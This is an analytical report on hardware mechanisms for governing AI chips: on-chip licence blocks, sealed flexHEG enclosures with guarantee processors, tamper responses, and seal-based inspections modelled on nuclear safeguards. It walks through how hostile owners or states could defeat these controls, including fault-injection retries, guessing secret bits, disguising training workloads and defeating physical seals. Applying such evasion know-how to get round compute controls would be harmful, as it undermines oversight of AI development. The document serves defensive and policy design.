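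Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against side channels and faults. In smart cards and payment terminals, such protection takes a lot of space, power and design effort. Side channels should be less of a problem here than in a smart card, because Petrie's main design checks signatures with a public key and has no secret to leak. But they could still reveal when a check is happening, which would help an owner time a fault, as they did with the Xbox One.

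Fault protection needs extra circuits, so Ansari's doubt about the size of the block is reasonable. But even if every block were five times larger, the blocks would make up only 2.5 per cent of the chip. Power use and the difficulty of fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout may be more serious limits.

The main disadvantage of these on-chip mechanisms is the time they would take to deploy. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Until then, smugglers can buy old chips.

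### Counters, replays, faults and disguised work

The owner gains nothing by switching the chip off, because the allowance restarts at zero. The owner would instead try to stop the allowance from falling. In the firmware design, the owner could tamper with the signals that the meter counts. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. For the security blocks, Petrie proposes putting several copies of the counter inside each block, so that altering one circuit wouldn't be enough to stop the count.

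An owner could reuse a licence only if the chip repeated a nonce. Suppose a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years. The issuer would sign about 36 trillion licences, but with 128-bit nonces, the probability that a new nonce matched any earlier one would still be only about 1 in 10²⁵. Interfering with the circuit that generates random numbers would be more likely to work, and Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness to prevent this.

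Having many blocks protects against faults less than one might expect. Suppose a disturbance to the chip's power supply makes each block accept an invalid licence 1 per cent of the time. Unlocking all 10,000 blocks at once would be practically impossible. But if the blocks that had accepted a licence kept their allowance while the others waited, the owner could keep trying, and after about 920 attempts only about one block would still be locked.

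Petrie would vary the timing of the checks and add detectors that clear a block's allowance when they sense a fault. The detectors are essential because without them the owner keeps the progress from each attempt. They can also be sensitive, because a false alarm would only mean that the owner needs a new licence, whereas in IBM's 4758 it destroyed the keys.

An owner might also look for useful work that avoids the blocks altogether. To prevent this, auditors would have to confirm from the chip's layout that every route for computation and data passes through several blocks.

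A plain licence doesn't require classifying the work, which is why Petrie thought the firmware version would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter. But a regulator may want to restrict AI training while leaving weather forecasting alone, which does require classification. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The data came from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Miners trying to earn only a few dollars a day from each card took about six months to find a mixture of work that defeated Nvidia's limiter.

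### Keys and algorithms that can't be replaced

Petrie would build the issuer's public key into the wiring of every block, so that an owner couldn't substitute another key. The issuer couldn't replace it either. If a thief obtained the matching private key, the chips would accept forged licences for the rest of their working lives.

Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips and requiring several key holders to sign each licence. If three out of five had to sign, a thief would need three keys, and the remaining holders could still sign licences if any two keys were lost. Protection against loss matters because losing all the keys would permanently halt every chip. Petrie also recommends that issuers keep the keys in hardware security modules, which suit them because an issuer, like a bank, wants the module to keep its secrets.

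In the firmware design, the regulator's key is part of the firmware, so Nvidia could change it through an update. But the design also depends on Nvidia's own signing key, and anyone who stole that key could sign firmware that has no usage limit.

The signature algorithm may fail even if nobody steals a key. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public one, and a new mathematical discovery might make this possible on an ordinary computer. As Ansari notes, if cryptography built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware has to be replaced. Because chips take years to develop and then stay in use for years, a chip could easily depend on an algorithm that its designers chose a decade earlier.

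On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, in tests of AI models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so it isn't clear whether ECDSA is one of them. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They can do this by changing software, but a chip with its signature check fixed in silicon would have to keep using the old algorithm.

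Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on every chip. Some would use post-quantum signatures, and others would use a secret key shared with the issuer. An owner who could forge ECDSA licences would still be unable to unlock the other blocks. However, the shared keys would have to be stored on the chip, where the owner could try to extract them.

Another kind of block would use no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences over five years, the owner would have seen at most 5,000 of the bits and would know about half of the 50 needed for a typical new licence. Petrie calculates that guessing the other 25 would take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

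That estimate assumes that the block keeps asking for the same bits after a wrong guess. If it chose new ones each time, the owner would sometimes get an easier request. Each bit has a half chance of being known and, if it isn't, a half chance of a correct guess, so the owner would get it right three quarters of the time. The chance of getting all 50 right would be

*0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million*

and the average wait would be about 20 days. A designer could fix this by asking for more bits from a larger secret, but it shows how easily a small choice can weaken a circuit that nobody can change later.

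### Does the limit have to be near perfect?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued that a mechanism of this kind "must be near perfect to provide long term value". Rohlf compared it to the digital locks on films and music, and pointed out that the mechanism would be hard to patch because the adversary would have the chip. Apple's security processor in the iPhone has mostly resisted attack, but a state trying to escape export controls would invest far more in breaking a chip than people who want to unlock their phones. Rohlf therefore expected adversaries to find and use any flaw.

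Ansari replies that, for anyone but a state, an attack need only cost more than compliance, which is the lower standard described in the first section. Petrie's 2025 design has a similarly limited aim, which is mainly to stop a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret $1 billion project, from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Spread over 10,000 chips, $1 billion is $100,000 per chip, over three times the price of a $30,000 GPU. A group facing that cost would do better to buy unrestricted GPUs from smugglers, which limits how much it would pay to defeat the blocks.

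The two positions are more similar than they sound, because Rohlf also wanted the effort of an attack to grow with the number of chips, and contrasted a programming error shared by all the chips with a key that an attacker has to extract from each one.

Rohlf's standard is right for whatever the chips share, including the licence-checking logic, the issuing key and the signature algorithm. A single flaw in these shared parts would make *c* almost zero, as the mining software did. Ansari's standard is enough for attacks that require work on each chip. Petrie's blocks fit this division fairly well, because a circuit of 40,000 transistors is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and physically attacking thousands of copies would be expensive.

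Rohlf also objected that if some equally powerful GPUs lack the mechanism, an adversary will use those instead. Better engineering can't solve this problem, so licensing would need the cooperation of every major chip maker. It would be much less effective if China produced enough competitive chips of its own.

### The fear of a hidden off-switch

An honest owner also has reason to worry about a chip that someone else can disable. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a GPU designed to comply with US export controls. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia could track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking. The United States had allowed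 H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they never should. It called a built-in off-switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also pointed out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a malicious shutdown could be dangerous.

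Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using keys held in escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in it, many users distrusted it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison with Clipper. CAIS Action Fund argues that Clipper was a classified programme designed to read private messages, whereas a location check would use open software under the owner's control and could not see or stop the chip's work. These are good answers for location checks but not for licences, because a chip that halts without permission has an off-switch, which the Act says it does not require.

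Defenders of licences therefore need a different argument. The off-switch in Petrie's design wouldn't be hidden from the owner, who would have to request each licence. Nor could the issuer shut the chip down with a secret command, though it could do so within days by refusing to renew the licence. The comparison with Clipper is partly fair, because licensing would give a great deal of power to whoever holds a few keys, which is Nvidia's main objection. But a licence wouldn't let the issuer read anyone's data.

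Owners may also worry that the chip could leak their data through the nonces it sends out. A nonce should be a random number, but encrypted data looks random too, so an owner can't tell by looking at a nonce whether it contains stolen information. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit nonces, each request would contain 160 kilobytes of nonces, enough for many pages of text. This would trouble a laboratory that keeps its GPUs on an isolated network for secrecy.

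Petrie proposes auditing the design and destroying a random sample of finished chips to compare their circuits with it. If one chip in 100 had an unauthorised change that examiners could recognise, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such chip. A regulator could use such a test to look for a secret way around the limit, and a buyer such as China could use it to look for a secret way to trigger the limit.

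An audit can't settle who should control the licences. Ansari regards this question as the main obstacle and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear facilities but can't switch them off remotely. One proposal is to require approval from all or most of a group of governments. If the United States and China both had to sign every licence, either could stop the other's chips. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running and neither could enforce a pause. A larger group with majority voting would avoid both outcomes, but the United States and China would each have to accept that other countries could vote to shut down its data centres.

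## Sealed enclosures around accelerators

A built-in licence check limits an accelerator only if the owner cannot rebuild the hardware around it. An owner who can replace the board's voltage regulators, sensors or connectors might disturb the voltage during a signature check, feed a false reading to a meter, or join machines that are supposed to stay separate.

Some firms already rework AI hardware commercially. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen companies in China that repair data-centre GPUs, mostly H100s, which Nvidia cannot legally service there. The firms diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. One firm in Shenzhen handles up to 500 AI chips a month, charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and has a test room that can hold 256 servers. Another handles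 up to 200 chips a month. O'Gara and colleagues also cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres.

The workshops, skills and customers exist, although none of this shows that anyone has removed a security feature, and restoring a board to its original design is easier than defeating a control on it. If defeating a control cost as much as a repair, *c* in the cost model from the first section would be $1,400 to $2,800, well below the $5,000 gain assumed there. The two Shenzhen firms could process 10,000 GPUs in about 14 months.

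A sealed enclosure would make this work more expensive. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small separate computer that checks what the accelerator does. They call the sealed unit a flexHEG. It is flexible because authorised parties could update its rules after the hardware is sold. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, commissioned the research.

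### A processor in the path of all data

A guarantee processor could simply measure an accelerator's power use or read its performance counters. Power readings give little detail, though, and an owner who controlled the accelerator's firmware could falsify the counters. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an *interlock*, in which the guarantee processor sits on the only path for data into and out of the accelerator. In their most ambitious version, it works as follows:

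1. The owner's server sends data and instructions. They reach the guarantee processor first, because no other data connection enters the enclosure.
2. The server declares each operation it wants, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor logs it.
3. The accelerator does the work. The guarantee processor repeats a random part of it and compares the results.
4. The guarantee processor encrypts whatever leaves, so that only approved devices can read it, and attaches a record of the computation behind it.
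5. When the job ends, the guarantee processor signs a statement for the verifier, for example that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's reports about itself. Even if the accelerator ran altered firmware or miscounted its work, it could receive data, deliver results and cooperate with other accelerators only through the guarantee processor. The root of trust moves from a huge chip with a secret design to a much smaller one that outsiders can inspect.

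The random checks need surprisingly little computing power. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU, which could repeat roughly one operation in 192. An owner who falsified a single operation would probably escape. After 1,000 false operations, the chance of having escaped every check would be

*(191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent*

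Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run about ten large operations a second. If 1 per cent of them were false, the owner would reach 1,000 false operations in less than three hours. This assumes that the owner cannot predict which operations the guarantee processor will check, and that the processor reads the accelerator's memory correctly. Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those reads.

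Counting the computation behind a large model also requires the guarantee processors to share records. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each guarantee processor kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000, because it would count its own operations twice. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed, and updates an entry only when a higher count arrives. For a million accelerators, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

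An owner could still try to pass off a half-trained model as ordinary input data to restart the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring either an auditor's approval or a wait of several months before large inputs can be used. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, an owner would need ten consecutive runs to reach 10²⁷, which would take well over two years.

The position of the guarantee processor determines how much data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne recommend building the guarantee processor into the network controller, which handles about 100 gigabytes a second and which another company can replace, as Amazon already makes its own. But neighbouring GPUs exchange data over direct links that bypass the network controller,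 so this design would require them all to be in the same enclosure.

If the enclosure were smaller, the links between GPUs would need encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits could do the work instead. Nvidia has since built such encryption for its own customers. According to VentureBeat, its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. A flexHEG could reuse these circuits, but the guarantee processor would have to control the keys, because otherwise it could not determine which accelerators were working together.

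### Chip, board, tray, rack or hall

The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to a whole building. In Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack, each board has two GPUs and each tray has two boards. The table compares the options, using surface areas estimated from typical dimensions and an example hall of 10,000 GPUs. The last column gives the breach cost above which an attacker would lose money, if each GPU were worth $5,000 to them.

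| Boundary | GPUs lost to one breach | Surface to protect | Route for heat | Breach must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.01 m² | Through the wall itself | $5,000 |
| Board | 2 | 0.5 m² | Through the wall, or by air or liquid | $10,000 |
| Tray | 4 | 0.9 m² | Air or liquid | $20,000 |
| Rack | 72 | 9 m² | Liquid | $360,000 |
| Hall | 10,000 | Over 2,000 m² | The building's cooling system | $50 million |

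An attacker gains little from breaching a small enclosure. At chip scale, the attacker would also probably need a focused ion beam, and the chip maker could add the protection before the accelerator entered the supply chain. But designers would have to fit the enclosure to each accelerator model. Companies other than the chip maker could develop an enclosure for a tray or rack sooner, because trays and racks have standard dimensions. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting smaller enclosures inside larger ones, since an outer wall makes it harder to use laboratory tools on an inner one.

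There is a precedent for enclosing a whole server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* lists the ENFORCER SRX1, a server certified to level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the older version of the US standard. This suggests that a box about the size of a server tray can pass level 4 testing, although an AI server gives off far more heat than most servers.

Nobody can completely seal a data hall, because staff go in and out every day, so proposals at this scale concentrate on the cables and doors. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the matching data and have it checked in a separate, privacy-preserving facility. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security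 Property*, Aarne proposes combining attestation across an entire data centre with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built halls that protect the owner's AI models from hostile states, and concludes that the halls can be built now with proven technology. If the owner were the adversary, the same walls and one-way data links would help a verifier only if someone other than the owner controlled them.

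### Getting the heat out

An accelerator gives off far more heat than a bank security module such as IBM's 4758. Nvidia's B200 GPU produces up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them can give off about 86 kilowatts.

One possibility is to put the wall between the chip and its cooler, so that the cooling system stays outside. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, calculated what would happen with a solid copper wall. The temperature difference across a wall is

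*ΔT = P·L / (A·k)*

where *P* is the heat, *L* the thickness of the wall, *A* the area of the chip and *k* the conductivity of the material. For a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres behind 2 centimetres of copper, the difference is about 42 °C. If the outside of the wall were at 20 °C, the chip would be at 62 °C, which is acceptable. A B200 spreads its heat over two pieces of silicon of roughly that size, so at 1,200 watts the difference would be about 36 °C.

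A copper enclosure would still need sensors to detect drilling. The 4758's sensors were conductors on flexible sheets, and copper conducts heat about 2,000 times better than plastic. By the same formula, a plastic sheet only a tenth of a millimetre thick would make the 700-watt chip more than 400 °C hotter. Sensors between the chip and the cooler would need a backing that conducts heat much better, or gaps in the sheet that an attacker might exploit.

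If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to cross the wall. Removing 1,200 watts with a coolant that warms by 10 °C takes about 6,000 litres of air a minute or about 1.7 litres of water, so air needs large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal foam, which lets air pass but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio inside the enclosure would detect changes in the foam's shape. Published tests of this kind of radio sensing used only metal probes, so a plastic or ceramic tool might be harder to detect.

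Liquid cooling needs only narrow pipes, which could have a similar barrier inside them. Or the liquid could circulate within the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit through a metal exchanger in the wall. The coolant would then need no opening into the enclosure, though a failed pump would be another reason to open it. The newest racks already use liquid cooling because it allows GPUs to sit closer together, and this makes the racks easier to enclose than the air-cooled servers they replace.

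### Repairs inside a sealed rack

Every authorised repair gives an owner an opportunity to tamper, so the best enclosure would never need opening. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, gives an idea of how often parts fail. If all 466 interruptions had been unexpected, hardware would have caused 78 per cent of them, or 363, and the rate for a 72-GPU rack would be

*363 / (16,000 × 54) × 365 × 72 ≈ 11 a year*

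Some interruptions were planned, so the true figure is closer to ten. At that rate, a single GPU would have a hardware interruption about once every seven years, a four-GPU tray about once every 21 months, and a hall of 10,000 GPUs about four times a day.

Most of these interruptions might not require opening the rack. Some faults clear when the machine restarts, and others are in cables or switches that could be outside the wall. If a GPU fails permanently, the owner can switch it off and continue with the other 71. Petrie and Aarne compare this to a solid-state drive, which has spare memory to replace areas that wear out. They think this approach would work better in Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's grids of accelerators, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

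If one hardware interruption in five is a permanent GPU failure, a sealed rack would lose two GPUs a year, or ten over five years. On average over that period, it would be missing five GPUs, or 7 per cent of its capacity. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would normally accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent, perhaps 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent only with high-level support. A sealed rack would then need unusually strong political backing, unless GPUs became more reliable.

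Evidence from the Chinese repair trade suggests that the problem may be worse. Industry sources told Reuters in 2025 that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. For a rack of 72, that implies 14 to 36 repairs a year. This rate is probably too high for a well-run data centre, because the estimate comes from people in the repair trade and the GPUs had often run around the clock for years without Nvidia's support. But Meta's figures cover only 54 days, too short a period to show much about ageing.

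Smaller enclosures make repairs easier. If each accelerator had its own, a technician could replace the unit without opening it, as data centres already do with faulty GPUs. A trusted workshop could then open the unit, repair it and seal it again. With tray-sized enclosures, one faulty GPU would also take three working ones out of service until a replacement arrived. That is still far less disruptive than opening a sealed rack, so for repairs an enclosure should be no larger than a tray.

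### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

When sensors detect an opening, the least drastic response is to erase the device's keys and any confidential data. This prevents forged reports and the theft of a model stored inside, but a hostile owner could still connect the accelerator to an ordinary server and train models without the guarantee processor. Erasure is enough if the verifier can notice that reports are missing and respond. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signed message that all is well, and that someone investigate when the messages stop.

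To prevent later use, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- **Capacitors** inside the enclosure could send a destructive voltage through the chip. This needs no change to the chip itself, so it could be added to existing accelerators.
- **Antifuses** are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip and make its multiplication circuits stop working once they close. Only the chip's maker could add them.
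- **Nanothermite**, a material that reacts very rapidly and gives off intense heat, could burn the chip's surface after a small electrical pulse. This is the most experimental method and could endanger people if badly designed.

Antifuses look the most promising for new chips because an attacker would have to undo a great many of them. In the 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues left open whether an automated focused ion beam could repair them quickly. If it could, the owner might restore a disabled chip, though probably at a high cost per chip.

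Permanent disabling would also prevent repair shops from fixing smuggled accelerators, because opening the enclosure would destroy the GPU inside. Most smuggled accelerators would still work for several years before failing.

The two responses differ greatly in how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose an owner has 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, every GPU has its own enclosure, and each enclosure has a false alarm once in 100 years on average. There would then be 1,000 false alarms a year. If they only erased keys, they would add about three interruptions a day to the 38 or so that hardware faults would cause at Meta's rate. Someone trusted would have to examine each affected device and give it new keys, which IBM's support team refused to do for the 4758.

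If each alarm destroyed the GPU, the owner would lose $30 million of equipment a year, or 5 per cent of the original investment over five years. At one false alarm in 1,000 years, the five-year loss would be 0.5 per cent. If a 72-GPU rack had the same alarm rate as a single-GPU enclosure, the average number of GPUs lost would not change, but each alarm would destroy 72 GPUs, worth more than $2 million.

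These averages assume that false alarms are independent. A cooling failure or a flaw in one batch of sensors could set off thousands at once, and an enemy could try to cause this. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it over a network, but someone able to overheat the building could still set it off. In the 2024 design, losing the sensors' backup battery would also count as tampering, so accelerators left in storage could be destroyed when their batteries ran down.

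### Can rival states trust the same processor?

Two governments that distrust each other would each fear that the other side had compromised a guarantee processor. An American verifier might worry that a Chinese factory had added a secret way to falsify reports, while a Chinese owner might worry that an American designer had added a way to steal data or switch off accelerators. Petrie and Aarne offer three ways to reassure both.

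Publishing the processor's design would let anyone look for flaws. Each side could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the design, as Petrie proposed for licensing blocks. This is practical for a small chip but would be very hard for a whole GPU, whose maker also has trade secrets to protect.

The guarantee processor could also run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure makes unauthorised changes easier to find. The user can choose among many equivalent configurations, so the factory cannot easily predict which part of the chip will do the sensitive work.

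A third option is to use processors from three makers, perhaps one American, one Chinese and one from a third country. All three would run the same instructions and vote on the result. A back door in one could not get a false report accepted, because the other two would outvote it. But it might still leak data, and Petrie and Aarne note that using more makers could increase the risk of sabotage by a single compromised processor. Voting would also miss an error in the instructions, because all three processors would repeat it.

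The enclosure's design is harder to publish than the processor's, because details of its protections help attackers. States that joined the design work could also introduce subtle weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure vulnerable to a particular type of laser. Their design keeps the enclosure and processor separate so that different parties can make them. A sensible division might be to publish everything about the processor and let each government add its own secret seal or sensor to the enclosure.

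A state could also divert accelerators before they are enclosed, if one factory ships them bare to a second factory that adds the enclosures. The accelerator's maker could prevent this by making each chip work only with a particular guarantee processor. That requires the maker's help, and the verifier would have to trust the accelerator after all, though only to enforce this pairing.

Some researchers would avoid a shared trusted chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could in principle use existing accelerators and off-the-shelf parts. It still needs guards, access controls and inspectors to check the wiring, but the inspectors would not have to examine the silicon closely. This system could be ready sooner than a flexHEG, but it would require more people around the machines.

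### Prototypes and tests

Existing prototypes mostly test the guarantee processor rather than the enclosure. In 2024 a team working alongside Petrie and colleagues was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. Another prototype monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail. A team that designs open, tamper-proof computing hardware, listed in PL Network's directory, reports that it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and raised seed funding from philanthropists.

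Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test, a planned 18-month project in which some participants build a system and others try to break it. In the first version, a replaceable management module starts before the server, checks its firmware and signs power measurements, while a programmable network controller observes and restricts the traffic. This design resembles the interlock that Petrie and Aarne recommend. Lucid Computing cites an assessment in which another organisation, Amodo, ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field.

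Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. Even $100 million is only $1,000 per GPU for an owner with 100,000 GPUs. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing a new guarantee processor 10 to 40. The enclosure estimate looks optimistic, given that IBM found manufacturing the 4758's enclosure at least as complex as designing it. The estimate also does not cover a version that destroys the chip.

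They wanted the technology ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. If integration went smoothly, they expected deployment to take two to four years. If the mechanism had to be part of the accelerator itself, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in advanced AI development. A manufacturer that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034.

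AI companies may pay for some of this work to protect their models from spies. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to defend AI laboratories against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around an accelerator's processing cores and memory. It notes that new hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories need to approach chip makers early. An enclosure built for this would also solve the heat and repair problems for a verifier. But its owner would expect to have the authority to open it, which a verifier could not allow.

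### Enclosures against a state

Petrie and colleagues set the goal of an enclosure that could resist even highly motivated states. In 2024 they said it was unclear whether a state could breach the best existing enclosures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", but they could not estimate the cost per device.

The difficulty of opening enclosures matters most if a state openly breaks a treaty. Suppose it has 100,000 GPUs and 500 teams, each able to open one enclosure a day without setting off the tamper response. The work would take 200 days if every GPU had its own enclosure, 50 days if each tray did, and about three days if each rack did. If half the attempts destroyed the contents, the state would also lose 50,000 GPUs. Three days would leave other governments almost no time to respond, so smaller enclosures, which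 also simplify repairs, give more protection against a state.

A state cheating in secret would have to do this work without leaving traces, so the enclosure would need to preserve evidence for inspectors rather than stop the attack.

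## Seals and inspections when the owner is a state

Evidence of tampering helps only if somebody looks for it, recognises it and can still respond. This is hardest to arrange when the owner is a government that wants to cheat on an AI agreement it has signed. Such a government controls the building, the guards and the border, and may have helped design the hardware.

### What a company or a state would do

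Petrie and Aarne analyse four scenarios, one in which attackers want to steal the owner's AI models and three in which the owner may cheat. In the *domestic oversight* scenario, a government checks a company on its own territory. Petrie and Aarne expect the company to cheat covertly and involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knows might talk. It might buy information about a firmware flaw, since a company caught using one can claim it was an accident. It might also open a few accelerators and report them lost before an inspector asks to see them.

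Volkswagen altered its cars so that they passed emissions tests they should have failed. An AI company could do something similar without breaking a seal, by making forbidden training look like permitted work whenever the hardware checks it. The Volkswagen case also suggests that a company can keep a larger secret than Petrie and Aarne assume, because dozens of employees took part.

In *treaty verification*, a state uses the hardware to show other states that it is keeping its promises. Cheating is covert here too, since a state willing to cheat openly could just stop sending reports. But a state might assign hundreds of specialists to cheating, and its security services already know how to keep such projects secret.

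In *treaty enforcement*, the hardware itself blocks forbidden work, so a state might also break the treaty openly and remove the controls. It could first practise secretly on a few dozen accelerators that it had reported as broken, then leave the treaty once it had a method fast enough to use on the rest.

The number of devices a state must compromise depends on its goal. Copying a protected model may take only one, while escaping a limit on large-scale work could take thousands or more (see the first section). Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state with a few compromised devices could break rules on how it uses a model or trains it further (fine-tuning), though only on a small scale.

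### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors states as owners of nuclear material. According to Ansari, the agency combines accounts of each state's declared nuclear material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

Inspectors measure some material, close the container and attach a seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the material again. Tamper-evident cameras record what happens between visits. Visits at short notice give the state little time to put things back in order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a further check, in which inspectors compare a plant with its declared design during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or pipes.

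Aarne and Petrie propose a similar system for AI. An international body would keep a register of protected accelerators and their owners. Inspectors would choose accelerators at random, confirm that the registered owner still had them and look for signs of tampering. A state would probably cut the power to an accelerator before opening it, so each one would also log when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain why. Owners would send dead accelerators to a trusted facility for destruction.

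The comparison with nuclear material is limited because, as Ansari points out, chips are not radioactive or detectable at borders, and anyone who obtains a model can copy it. Seals protect only what a state has declared. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A secret data centre of unregistered chips would have no seals, so finding it would depend on intelligence work, satellite images and records of chip production.

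### How quickly ordinary seals failed

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent years trying to defeat seals. In the mid-1990s, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reported on 94 kinds, including adhesive tapes, metal cables, bolts and a few electronic devices. Most were in widespread use. The team got past all 94 without leaving any evidence that the usual inspection procedure would detect.

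| 132 successful attacks | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.3 minutes | 3 seconds | 125 minutes |
| Cost | $56 | $0.15 | $750 |

The times are for one well-practised person and exclude the time spent devising the attack. The costs are for a single attack, and a second one on the same kind of seal would cost much less because the tools are reusable. Expensive seals were hardly any better, as each extra dollar in price added, on average, less than a second to the time needed to defeat a seal.

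Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, described 289 attacks in a study that added 198 seals, and again every seal failed quickly. Simple changes to a seal or its use could often have helped a great deal, but almost nobody made them. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, reported that at least 20 of the seals they had defeated were in use for nuclear purposes somewhere in the world.

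Johnston and colleagues called treaty monitoring a "backwards security problem", because the suspected cheat owns the site and the inspectors are usually outside it. Inspectors are sometimes allowed only to watch while the host's staff attach the seals. A staff member could leave a seal not quite closed, or hide it in one hand and attach a different one. One remedy is to let inspectors keep some of the seals or used parts for examination. The team also criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its own inspectors, whom a cheating state might try to recruit.

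Johnston's team thought that conventional seals had a basic fault. An opened seal has to preserve the evidence of the intrusion until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the damage or make a counterfeit. The team proposed *anti-evidence* seals, which start with a secret showing that nobody has opened them and erase it at the first intrusion.

Their prototype, the Time Trap, used less than $8 of parts. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the time and a secret code for that minute, and erases the codes for all later times. An inspector who opens it at 1:22 should see 1:22 and a code that headquarters can confirm. If an intruder opened it earlier, the display shows an earlier time, and a counterfeit seal cannot produce the right code. By 2006 the team had four such designs, listed in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals*.

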